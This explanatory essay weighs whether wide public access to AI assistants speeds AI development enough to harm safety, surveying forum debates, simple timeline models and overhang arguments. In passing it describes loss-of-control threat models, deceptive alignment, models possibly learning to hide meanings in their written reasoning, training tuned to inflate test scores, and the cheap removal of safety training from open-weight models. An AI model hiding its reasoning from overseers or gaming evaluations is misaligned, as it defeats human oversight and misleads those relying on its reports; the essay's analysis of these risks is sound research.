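# Does giving the public access to AI assistants harm AI safety by speeding up AI development?

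## What the question asks and what it compares

An LLM assistant is a large language model that its developer has trained to follow instructions and offers as a chatbot, a coding agent or a paid programming interface. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. Anyone who signs up can use one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with over a hundred expert contributors, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Some researchers who worry that advanced AI could escape human control think public access brings that danger sooner, because it attracts money and competitors, speeds up research and lets more developers build powerful systems. Others with the same worry answer that wide access helps safety or changes little, or that what laboratories do in private with unreleased models matters more.

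### Assistants and kinds of access

Developers build an assistant in two main stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network on an immense number of examples from the internet, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a person asks. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI (2022) described how it did this for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked different answers to the same message. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its scores to improve the assistant further.

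The product around the model adds a chat window, filters, web search or other tools, so one model can reach people in several ways. The simplest is a free chatbot, where a person types a message and reads the reply. OpenAI first released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", hoping to learn about the model's weaknesses.

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send text to the model and receive text back, so a small company can build a product on a model it could not afford to train. Customers usually pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog's roundup of vendors' price lists, gives $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model at its release. When OpenAI (2020) opened its first API, for the GPT-3 family of models, it gave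 three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models: the revenue would pay for research, few others could afford to run models of that size, and the company could cut off customers who misused them. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers on the platform.

A coding agent is an assistant that can use tools to read a software project's files, write and run code, look at the errors and try again. A person sets the goal but not each step. Coding agents matter more to this dispute than assistants that only chat, because so much of AI research consists of writing and running code.

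In a restricted programme, the developer chooses the users. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. Giving different users different capabilities is called tiered access.

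Open-weight models differ from hosted ones because anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers that training produces, can keep the model permanently. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, shut out a user, and retire the model. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Safety training also doesn't hold up well against someone determined to remove it. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid it in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing.

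Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks when choosing among them. The dispute here concerns the middle of that range. Wide access means that anyone can sign up to use an assistant, free or paid, while the developer keeps the model's weights. This includes public chatbots, ordinary APIs and coding agents, but excludes restricted programmes and open weights. A rival can still copy part of a hosted model's ability without having its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

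### Unaligned systems and the value of time

An unaligned system is an AI system whose behaviour does not reliably follow what its developers and users intend. This can happen without anyone wanting it. Developers train a model by rewarding certain behaviour, and the reward may not fully match what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

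Such a failure is harmless in a game, but people fear it in systems capable enough to stop anyone from correcting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it, whether people gave up control gradually or the systems actively undermined it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the main arguments that this could happen. In one, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI systems able to disempower humanity are feasible by 2100, that developers will build misaligned ones because alignment is an extremely difficult technical problem, and that those systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith limits the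 concern to systems that have advanced capabilities, can plan and act towards goals, and have strategic awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what power over people and resources would make possible.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. A reader who firmly agrees with the sceptics will think faster AI development adds little risk of this kind, so most of the dispute about access will not matter to them.

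For those who do worry, dates matter because capability development, which makes AI systems able to do more, runs alongside safety work, which makes them follow people's intentions or helps people detect and contain the ones that do not. Shorter timelines, meaning earlier dates at which AI systems reach a given level of capability, leave fewer years for safety work and for the laws and institutions that might accompany it. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, adds a reason for urgency. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. AI systems that could do the same work might add the equivalent of millions more and then help build better successors, compressing years of progress into months or less. People would enter such a period with only the safety methods they had already finished, and would have little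 time to invent others.

However, the value of extra time depends on how people use it. Safety researchers may learn less in a year with nothing realistic to study than in a month with a capable model. A pause can also create an overhang, which is capability that developers could reach quickly but have not yet built or used. Progress may then come later in a jump.

### The claim

The claim is that wide access speeds up capability development, and that the harm from this exceeds the gain to safety. Evidence of a speed-up does not establish the second part. Suppose, hypothetically, that releasing an assistant to the public brings a dangerous level of capability forward by six months, but researchers and regulators learn from public use what would otherwise have taken them a year to learn. People would then be better prepared for the danger, even though it came sooner. If the release instead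 brought the danger forward by a year and saved only six months of learning, it would be harmful on balance.

The claim is about how AI assistants affect the pace of AI development, which is a separate question from whether people misuse them for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Asking a chatbot for a phishing email is misuse, but it does nothing to bring unaligned AI closer. Researchers who worry about faster AI development have in mind thousands of requests like that of a graduate student who asks for help with the code that trains a neural network. She has broken no rule, and no sensible safeguard would stop her. The two questions overlap in practice, because a developer that restricts a model for fear of cyberattacks also keeps it from people who would have used it for AI research.

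People who accept that the claim states the issue fairly still disagree about four effects. First, public sales and publicity may pay for larger models and draw competitors into a race, though the money and competitors might have come anyway. Second, assistants help with reading the literature, generating hypotheses, debugging code and interpreting results. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) describes these tasks for science in general, but it is unclear how much of this uplift (how much more or faster someone works with an assistant than without) reaches AI research, and whose. Third, access may let more developers build powerful systems, by lowering the skill they need or by giving them a model to distil. Fourth, outside researchers, users and governments who can use a system may find faults that its developer would have missed.

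### Four comparisons

Whether a release is net harmful depends on what would have happened without it. Bengio and colleagues discuss this idea for open-weight models as "marginal risk", meaning how far a release raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They also warn that small increases can add up. Ten releases may each look harmless compared with the one before, but together advance the field considerably.

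The mildest alternative is for the laboratory to build the same model and sell it to the same public at a later date. OpenAI did something close to this when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026; Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of a successor nearly two months later. Under this comparison, wide access is responsible only for the effects of the earlier release, which may be very small if a rival would have released something similar in the meantime.

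Releasing a model only to selected users keeps some revenue and some outside testing but excludes the general public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the model went first to about 20 partners approved by the US government, with broad access to follow. In this comparison, the answer depends on whether the excluded people would mainly have helped advance AI capabilities or mainly have found problems.

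A laboratory can also use the model only internally. This preserves the speed-up to the laboratory's own research and widens the release gap, which is the difference between the best model inside a laboratory and the best one the public can use. The gap can be measured in months or in points on a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Compared with internal use, wide access adds sales revenue, the research speed-up that comes from public use, and public knowledge of what such models can do.

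Wide access looks most harmful when compared with not building the model, because without the model there is no private speed-up either. But much of that harm comes from the decision to build the model.

The effect of each alternative also depends on how many laboratories adopt it. A company that delays release alone may lose customers to a competitor without slowing AI development, while a rule that made every company wait could slow development across the industry.

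The answer depends heavily on what the release is compared with, as the launch of ChatGPT shows. OpenAI had finished training the GPT-3.5 series, on which ChatGPT was based, early in 2022, and its API customers had been building on models of the GPT-3 family since 2020. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported at the time that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a similar chatbot named Sparrow but had decided against releasing it for security reasons, and that Google was trying out another, LaMDA, in a test environment. If the launch is compared with a world in which OpenAI never built GPT-3.5, its effects include everything that followed from the model, including new investment. If it is compared with a world in which OpenAI offered the chatbot only to its existing API customers, its effects are only those of the free chat window and the attention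 it drew, since tens of thousands of developers already had much of the capability.

If the comparison is with a launch six months later, the answer depends on what Google and DeepMind would have done in the meantime. If either had opened a chatbot to the public, OpenAI's delay would have changed little. If both had kept holding back until a competitor moved, the delay would have gained most of those six months. The Decoder's account is consistent with both possibilities, because the rivals had chatbots but had chosen not to release them widely.

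### Releases from 2020 to 2026

OpenAI at first gave access only to approved applicants and later opened ChatGPT to everyone. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were running both general releases and restricted programmes.

| Date | Release | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3 API | Approved applicants, in a private beta | OpenAI |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone, free | The Decoder |
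| 2025 | DeepSeek's R1; OpenAI's first open-weight models since 2019 | Anyone, by download | Bengio and colleagues |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved partners at first | Constantin |
| Late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | Bloomberg |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | A small group of vetted customers | CNA |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone who signs up | TecAdmin |
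| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Mainly verified organisations | TecAdmin |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | API customers | TecAdmin |

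## The case that wide public access is net harmful

People who think wide access does net harm rely on three premises: safety work needs time, public access leaves less of it, and safety researchers don't gain enough from the access to make up for the lost time. They developed much of this argument from late 2022 onwards in posts and comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. They were usually discussing a particular decision, such as OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT or its plan to use AI systems for alignment research, the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems follow people's intentions.

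### Why safety work needs time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, argues strongly in *The Problem* that more time is needed. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's technical understanding, and it says fast progress has caught governments and voters unprepared.

People much less pessimistic than MIRI can accept the premise. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by staff of the AI safety company Conjecture, is addressed to anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI is above 10%.

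The blogger Scott Alexander explained the complaint with an analogy in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. Environmentalists are doing research and lobbying that would have solar power ready by 2045, but ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that will put every major city under water by 2031. Their work is as good as before, but it will now arrive 14 years too late. Alexander calls this burning timeline. The analogy is incomplete because a language model can help the people who study language models, while super-oil would not help develop solar power. Alexander also reports OpenAI's reply that having the AI systems speeds up alignment research and helps society adjust.

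That help may not replace lost years if the pace of safety research depends on steps that must be done in order. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* cites a point from Nate Soares of MIRI, that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if other parts go faster. In these parts, a researcher has to understand one result before she can see what to ask next, so a hundred assistants working in parallel don't save much time. Soares also thinks capability development is easier to divide among many workers, in which case assistants would help it more. A commenter on the Conjecture post disagreed and complained that Soares had given no real evidence for this difference.

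### Hype and funding after ChatGPT

In 2023, the usual argument was that chatbots brought dangerous AI closer by drawing attention, which brought in money and competitors. The fullest exchange about this followed Andrew Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought OpenAI had reduced the risk from AI on balance because its useful but visibly fallible products had let the public discuss AI in concrete terms.

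One reply to Critch's post passed on a counterargument from a private discussion, which held that a release should be credited only with good effects that would not have happened without it. If OpenAI had never released GPT-4 and the whole field had moved more slowly as a result, some later product would still have given the public the same frightening warning, perhaps at about the same stage of AI capability. The race between companies, however, would have been weaker. If so, the release should be faulted for intensifying the race and not credited with the warning.

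This argument holds only if the later warning would have been as effective, and the commenter who passed it on had doubts about that. Google was probably about six months from releases of its own. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 had also arrived so close together that people became alarmed. If the releases had been more spread out, people might have got used to each one without reacting.

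Another participant offered two deliberately extreme models of what limits the speed of AI development. In one, the price of computing alone determines when dangerous AI arrives, so a company that releases good models early doesn't change the date and only gives researchers more to study beforehand. In the other, progress depends on a sequence of insights, and reaching any of them early makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. The participant thought the real world was closer to the second model and guessed that OpenAI had brought dangerous AI three to seven years closer, but admitted this was only "eyeballing".

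That guess measures the effect of building the models, rather than of giving the public access to them. It compares the actual world with one in which OpenAI never scaled GPT-2 up to GPT-3 and never invested in training on human feedback. Most of the effect would remain if OpenAI had kept the models private. The model based on computing, however, understates the effect of public access. Money from customers and enthusiastic investors pays for chips, so a popular product could bring the date forward even if no one had a new idea.

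Another comment in the thread better isolates the launch's effect. Before ChatGPT, safety researchers could already use a similar OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and were doing good work with it. The commenter granted that ChatGPT helped alignment research a little, but saw few researchers working very differently because of it. The launch did bring public attention and a large amount of venture capital, most of it for general capabilities. If this is right, the free chat interface produced most of the acceleration and little of the safety gain. The argument is much weaker against the API, which researchers were already using.

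One commenter asked whether the public could have become concerned without the hype, since the hype was a large part of why people were calling for regulation. Commenters in the thread didn't settle this. Estimates of the time lost to the extra money and competition come later and are given in weeks and months.

### Who has to prove what

Writers at Conjecture argue that speeding up progress towards dangerous AI is plainly bad, in the way that stealing is, and that anyone who proposes it as a means to safety should have to show an overwhelming case, not just a plausible one. They don't try to measure the damage.

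They give two reasons for such a high standard. First, money, prestige and excitement about new models reward capability development, so clever people will keep finding arguments for it, whether or not those arguments are true. Second, a developer can act alone. If nine out of ten cautious companies decide that a release is unsafe, the tenth can still go ahead. The decision therefore tends to fall to the most optimistic company, which may simply be mistaken.

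The Conjecture writers give three reasons to reject the most common defence of a release, that someone else would soon have done the same. First, competition had not been strong enough to guarantee this, because few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. Second, small contributions add up if everyone dismisses their own. Third, progress compounds, so a small push early on can bring catastrophe much closer.

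A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind disputed that third answer, and the mathematics supports the objection. Suppose capability C grows exponentially at rate k, so dC/dt = kC. A discovery that multiplies capability by m brings every later threshold closer by ln(m)/k years, whether it happens early or late. If capability doubles each year, a one-off gain of 10% saves about seven weeks. That saving stays the same even as the absolute gap between the two capability curves grows. In the post's graph, a seemingly small push had a huge effect only because it equaled a third or a half of all the remaining progress.

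The writers replied that if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion for AI, and that sum grows by 20% a year, it will be worth about $12 billion after ten years, far more than the same sum attracted later. The critic asked why anyone should measure the effect in dollars. But the example points to a case that the critic's equation leaves out. If the investment raises the growth rate k, it brings the date forward more the earlier it comes. A growth rate 5% higher from the start shortens ten years to about nine and a half, and the same increase halfway through saves only half as much time. So the compounding argument fails for a single trick that makes models better, but it may hold for a product that keeps bringing in money.

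A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, reported that large advances in AI and other technologies didn't seem to change the rate of progress afterwards. That would suggest that early gains last, because progress doesn't slow down later to offset them. However, the work was unpublished and used a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

The critic also thought the post had the incentives wrong, because many alignment researchers feel uncomfortable about contributing to the danger and their peers reward them for working on safety. This seems a fair objection to what the post says about researchers, but it applies less to a company deciding whether to sell an assistant, because the company does have a financial incentive to sell. The demand for a high standard of proof therefore suits public releases better than the research projects the post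 discusses. But that demand only puts the burden of proof on the people who want wide access, and they may be able to meet it.

### Three ways the plan could work

A comment thread from late 2022 gives the clearest account of what people making this case would have to show. Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* praised OpenAI for publishing an alignment plan and invited readers to criticise it. OpenAI proposed to train models on human feedback, use models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually have AI systems do alignment research.

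One commenter spent about two hours on a list of objections. One of them was that the plan needs at least one of the following to be true:

- AI assistants can help only with alignment research.
- Assistants can help with any research, but OpenAI can restrict them to alignment.
- Everyone uses them for everything, but there is enough time to solve alignment anyway.

The commenter thought all three were false. An assistant that helps with alignment research would surely help with capability development too, and OpenAI's record gave no reason to expect it to keep its tools to itself. If there were enough time anyway, people could solve alignment without assistants.

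Another reader found a mistake in that last step. Perhaps alignment researchers are going to run out of time as things stand, but would finish if assistants sped them up more than they sped up everyone else. In that case there is enough time only because of the assistants. The commenter agreed and rewrote the argument around two quantities, how much assistants speed up each kind of work and how far they spread into capability development. The plan now needs one of these:

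- Assistants speed up alignment research much more than capability development.
- They speed up both about equally, but OpenAI can largely keep them out of capability development.
- The speed-up and the spread are about equal for both, but there is enough time anyway.

The new version of the argument is harder to rebut. If assistants speed up capabilities and alignment work equally and everyone uses them, alignment researchers get as much done before the danger arrives as they would have without assistants. If that amount is enough, the assistants weren't needed.

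The commenter doubted that assistants would favour alignment, but suggested a possible defence of the idea, which is that perhaps people can't solve alignment without help, so any help makes an enormous difference. *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* offers a more ordinary defence. It argues that alignment work is mostly thinking and writing, while capability development is mostly coding, so tools that help people think should favour alignment. But the most heavily used research assistants are coding tools. *LLMs for Alignment Research* reports that models of the time could help with programming, although their code needed several corrections, but produced "garbage" on technical safety questions. This is one person's experience with models that are now old, but it shows that assistants can help capability development more than alignment.

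*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that an unaligned system is far easier to build than an aligned one, so most advances that could help with alignment are easier to use for building a powerful system without aligning it. It's also hard to judge whether an assistant has produced good alignment research, because experts disagree about which of their own results matter. Work on capabilities is easier to check, since a programmer can run the code and see whether the model's score goes up.

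Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, had conceded part of this. The post quotes him as saying that most of the time spent on empirical alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so by the time AI systems contribute much to alignment, they may already be automating machine-learning research. He thought this would happen with or without his team's work. The post's writer objects that this doesn't explain why the outcome would be acceptable. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* expresses deep scepticism about the alignment plan that OpenAI announced in 2023, and its writer couldn't see how the plan would make the hard parts of the problem easier.

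A company could avoid the problem if it were able to restrict its assistants to alignment research. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* says this would need strong security and a competent organisation, and predicts that commercial incentives will push companies to use their research tools to speed up everything. A developer that gives the public wide access can't impose this restriction, because it has no practical way to tell which users are working on alignment.

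One objection is that an alignment team can't choose whether AI assistants exist. A reader of the OpenAI thread said the team must either use language models or be left behind once AI systems automate machine-learning research, but added that the lack of an alternative doesn't make using them a good option. Perhaps everyone would be safer if all the companies agreed not to build assistants, but no team inside one company can bring that about.

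The commenter accepted most of this, agreeing that if assistants exist, alignment researchers should use them. But if the assistants work poorly, and making them useful for alignment requires improvements that also help capability development and will leak out, the commenter thought doing nothing would be better, though a third option would be better still. The objection is a good defence of the alignment team, but not of the company's decision to sell the assistant to everyone, which other people made separately.

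### A simple model

A small calculation makes the disagreement more precise. It is only an illustration, and none of the numbers in it are measurements.

Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level in *T* years without wide access. If wide access makes capability development *a* times as fast and safety research *s* times as fast, AI reaches that level in *T*/*a* years, and people complete *s*/*a* times as much safety research before then. Wide access therefore increases the amount of safety research completed in time only if *s* is larger than *a*.

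Parliaments, courts and regulators also have work to do before that point. If assistants don't speed them up, they will complete only 1/a as much as they otherwise would have, however large s is.

If T is 10 years and wide access speeds up AI development by a factor of 1.25 (a = 1.25), eight years remain. If it speeds up safety research by the same factor (s = 1.25), researchers complete as much as they would have without wide access, which is why the commenter says an equal speed-up gains nothing. If s is 1.5, they complete 20% more. In both cases, institutions complete 20% less of their slow work.

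| | No wide access | s = 1.25 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until the danger point | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Safety research completed, in years of work at the old speed | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Law-making and institution-building completed, in years of work | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Whether the last column is better than the first depends on how much each kind of work matters. If safety research has weight w and institutional work has weight 1 − w, and the weighted proportions completed are added together, wide access breaks even when s = 1 + (a − 1)/w. With equal weights and a = 1.25, that happens at s = 1.5, where a 20% gain in safety research cancels a 20% loss in institutional work. If safety research is only a tenth of the useful preparation, s has to reach 3.5 to break even at the same a.

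The figure of a tenth comes from a commenter on the Conjecture post, who used it as a rough guess. On that guess, bringing capabilities forward by a month does ten times as much harm as an extra month of safety research does good. The commenter was asking whether safety researchers should worry about accidentally advancing capabilities, and concluded that they mostly shouldn't, because their effect on capabilities was so small. Public access could have a much larger effect, which would make the factor of ten matter more.

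The weighted sum also assumes that good research can make up for missing laws. If both are necessary, a 20% gain in one may not help at all without the other. Likewise, if some necessary line of serial research takes nine years and no assistant can shorten it, researchers won't complete it in eight, even if s is 10 for everything else.

Several of the other simplifications favour the case for harm. The model treats all years as equally useful, although the last few may be worth more because there will be capable systems to study. It assumes that faster progress now isn't followed by slower progress later, but people who worry about overhang disagree. It also assumes that legislators learn nothing from seeing the technology in use. Critch thinks they and the public learn a great deal, which would speed up institutional work too.

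The model also treats a and s as independent, which they probably aren't. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch points out that companies use advances in alignment almost at once. An AI that does what people want is a better product and a better tool for the company's developers, so some of what raises s will also raise a. Critch doesn't conclude that releases are harmful, and he was glad that OpenAI brought GPT-4 to the public quickly.

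The values of a and s also depend on what wide access replaces. If safety researchers would otherwise have had the model through a restricted programme, public access adds little to s but may still add to a. The case for harm looks strongest in this comparison.

### More developers, more chances of a careless one

Even if wide access didn't speed up AI development, it could do harm by changing who builds powerful AI. Safety depends on the least careful developer that succeeds, so a larger number of capable developers is dangerous even if most of them behave well.

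Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made an early version of this argument in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024). He supposed that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and that there is a "hard takeoff", in which AI abilities grow too quickly for people to react. Open-sourcing everything would then make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. Sutskever was writing about whether OpenAI should publish its science, so the argument applies less directly to public assistants, whose users don't receive the science or the weights. Those users might still get help with code and experiments that once required a specialist, or use the assistant's outputs to distil a rival model.

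The more developers can build a dangerous system, the more likely it is that at least one such system escapes control. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of building one that escapes, the chance that at least one does so is about 23% with five developers and about 40% with ten. The newcomers may also be less careful than the established laboratories, since they have smaller safety teams and are trying to catch up. If the five additional developers each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one escape rises to about 54%.

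Real developers copy one another's training methods, so they aren't independent in this way. They may all make the same mistake or all avoid it, so adding more of them matters less than in the calculation. But each new competitor also gives the existing ones a reason to hurry, which could raise the 5% for everybody.

The argument also depends on wide access creating developers who can build a dangerous system. Small companies building products on someone else's API don't qualify, however many there are. The unscrupulous builder Sutskever described already had an overwhelming amount of hardware, which an AI assistant doesn't supply.

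## The case that wide public access helps safety or does little harm

Some people who defend public releases are as frightened of AI as their opponents. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Andrew Critch praised OpenAI's releases but put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%. He had signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and he wanted regulators to stop Microsoft from deploying AI at scale because he considered its releases reckless. But he worried that attacks on a fairly open company such as OpenAI would teach other companies to be less open. Other defenders of access don't expect people to lose control of AI.

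### What people learn about the models

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in detail that knowledge about AI is worth some acceleration of its development. He wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals (later renamed METR), a group that tested whether models were becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe. He wanted the group to publish its test tasks, its results and its observations about what models did well and badly. He also favored sharing details of how the group built its test agents when the results were hard to explain without them, even if those details slightly improved on the state of the art.

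Christiano thought a better understanding of what AI models can do would reduce risk in several ways. Developers who underestimate their own models spend too little on precautions. For instance, how well a laboratory should guard a model against theft depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Governments react to dangerous abilities once someone has demonstrated them. Even a careful developer can fail if it wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

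He accepted that publishing does some harm, because people who had underestimated the models might invest more and researchers who knew the weaknesses might fix them faster. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as this harm. He reasoned that the people pushing hardest for progress already knew what the models could do, so publishing would mostly inform everyone else. The people pushing for progress were also running into shortages of chips, money and trained staff, so further excitement would speed them up less and less.

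The argument so far is about information, and a laboratory can publish test results for a model it never sells. Some of the argument also applies to access, because a public chatbot lets an official or a journalist see what a model can do without relying on the developer's report. Using the model may also show them things that tests miss, which would make published scores a poor substitute. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever suggested that developers design some of their training to make test scores look good at release, which might help explain why models do better on tests than in real work.

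Christiano's estimate of the harm doesn't apply to a public launch, so his ratio of five or ten to one can't be used to justify one. Test results attract investment only by changing people's minds, but a product also brings in customers' money and gives other developers a research tool.

Christiano doubted that publishing would speed up new techniques much, because people tend to find them independently. One of his examples was chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which several people discovered separately within two months of GPT-3's release. But he also thought the technique had failed to spread at first, partly because it didn't yet work well and partly because few people had access to GPT-3. If so, restricted access helped delay an important advance in capabilities, which counts against wide access.

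Christiano's argument answers the Conjecture writers' demand for an overwhelming case before anyone speeds up AI. He thought there was no safe default, because keeping the public ignorant could also end in catastrophe. He agreed that a small group shouldn't act against the consensus about risk, but he believed, without offering a survey as evidence, that most AI safety researchers favoured sharing.

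### Agents that people can inspect

Christiano was also unusually relaxed about faster progress in language model agents. In 2023 these were usually programs such as AutoGPT, which asks a language model to break a goal into steps, carries out each step, and gives the result back to the model. People can read the steps and judge whether each is reasonable. If these programs work well, developers can reach a given level of usefulness with a weaker underlying model. Christiano thought this would reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, because he associated that danger with large models whose workings nobody designed.

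He still expected better agents to attract investment. He tentatively guessed that progress in agents was good on balance, but he strongly discouraged anyone from working on agents as a way to improve safety.

A commenter on the post objected that future agents wouldn't look like this, because companies would train them end to end by reinforcement learning in complicated, game-like environments. This training rewards an agent for completing the whole task, whether or not a person would approve of each step. The commenter expected such agents to do more of their planning internally and to be among the hardest kinds of AI to audit or align. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference to performance. He offered to bet that models would gain more and more from written reasoning and tools, compared with answering immediately.

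The commenter was right about the training, and Christiano's guess that it would matter little now looks wrong. In the 2025 interview, Sutskever said developers could build a huge variety of reinforcement-learning environments, and he treated building them as ordinary practice. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls such models a new paradigm.

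But he was right that written reasoning, which people can inspect, would become more valuable. Later commenters disagreed about how far to trust it. One pointed out that models struggled to combine two or three facts without writing anything down, so difficult reasoning would have to appear in the text. Another answered that models already do easier reasoning without writing it down, that training could teach them to hide meanings in ordinary-looking text, and that the written reasoning of DeepSeek's model already contained strange passages.

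This weakens the case for welcoming faster progress in agents, but not the case for publishing what they can do. Christiano thought either case was enough to justify sharing information, and the commenter who criticised his view of agents agreed that sharing was still good overall. But companies now sell coding agents that they trained by reinforcement learning, so defenders of public access to these agents can't rely on the safety advantages that Christiano saw in programs made of readable steps.

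### Overhang

Christiano's other reason for tolerating progress in agents was overhang, a buildup of unused ability in models. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on learning to build agents from them, the overhang would grow. Eventually someone would see how much money agents could make, investment would surge, and developers would make all the easy improvements at once. By then the underlying models would be much stronger, so AI would jump to a dangerous level with little warning. Early work on agents uses up the easy improvements while the models are still weak, which leaves less room for a jump.

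The simple model in the previous section leaves out the possibility that speeding up AI now slows progress later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 of a day plausible. He also thought a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because researchers could then study the failures they cared about.

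Suppose each day lost now adds *c* days to the later period, and each of those later days is worth *v* days now. Losing time now is worthwhile if *c* × *v* is greater than 1. Christiano guessed that *c* is 0.5 and *v* is 2, which gives exactly 1, so technical work would break even. He expected policy work to gain overall, because governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. But if *c* is only 0.2, each later day must be worth more than five days now for the loss to be worthwhile.

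For public access, *c* depends on what the customers' money buys. Christiano noted that *c* must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the danger a day closer. He thought it was positive for software and well below zero for improvements in chip supply and quality. If a company buys chips that already exist, it gets a boost now but has to wait for new factories before it can get another. If the money pays for the factories, it removes that later delay. Sales of a popular assistant can fund both, so the net effect may be to regain some of the lost time or to lose more of it.

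Christiano thought it would have been safer if a larger research community had trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, because further progress would then have been harder to make and easier to regulate. But by 2023 he thought acceleration in general did more harm than good, because society was investing more in understanding AI and companies were already on course for an enormous increase in scale.

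Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, guessed that OpenAI had a related argument in mind. If researchers find the efficient methods early, further progress will depend on giant computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If they don't, a moderately superhuman AI might find those methods itself and improve rapidly without new hardware. Alexander doubted that anyone would make good use of the extra time this was supposed to provide. The alignment researchers he had talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. One said the argument for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

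Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on Christiano's post, is that people who practise building agents now will be able to do more with stronger models when those arrive.

Even if the overhang argument is right, it supports doing the research, which a laboratory can do in private. The argument for letting the public use the results is that people need time to adapt.

### Gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems generally smarter than humans. If a laboratory developed several generations of a model in secret and released only the last, the public would experience years of progress all at once. By releasing successively stronger models, OpenAI hoped to give people and institutions time to try them, adapt the economy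 and pass regulations while the stakes were fairly low. It also hoped to learn from its mistakes, so that it wouldn't have to get everything right on the first attempt.

OpenAI added that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. It didn't say how it would determine that this had happened.

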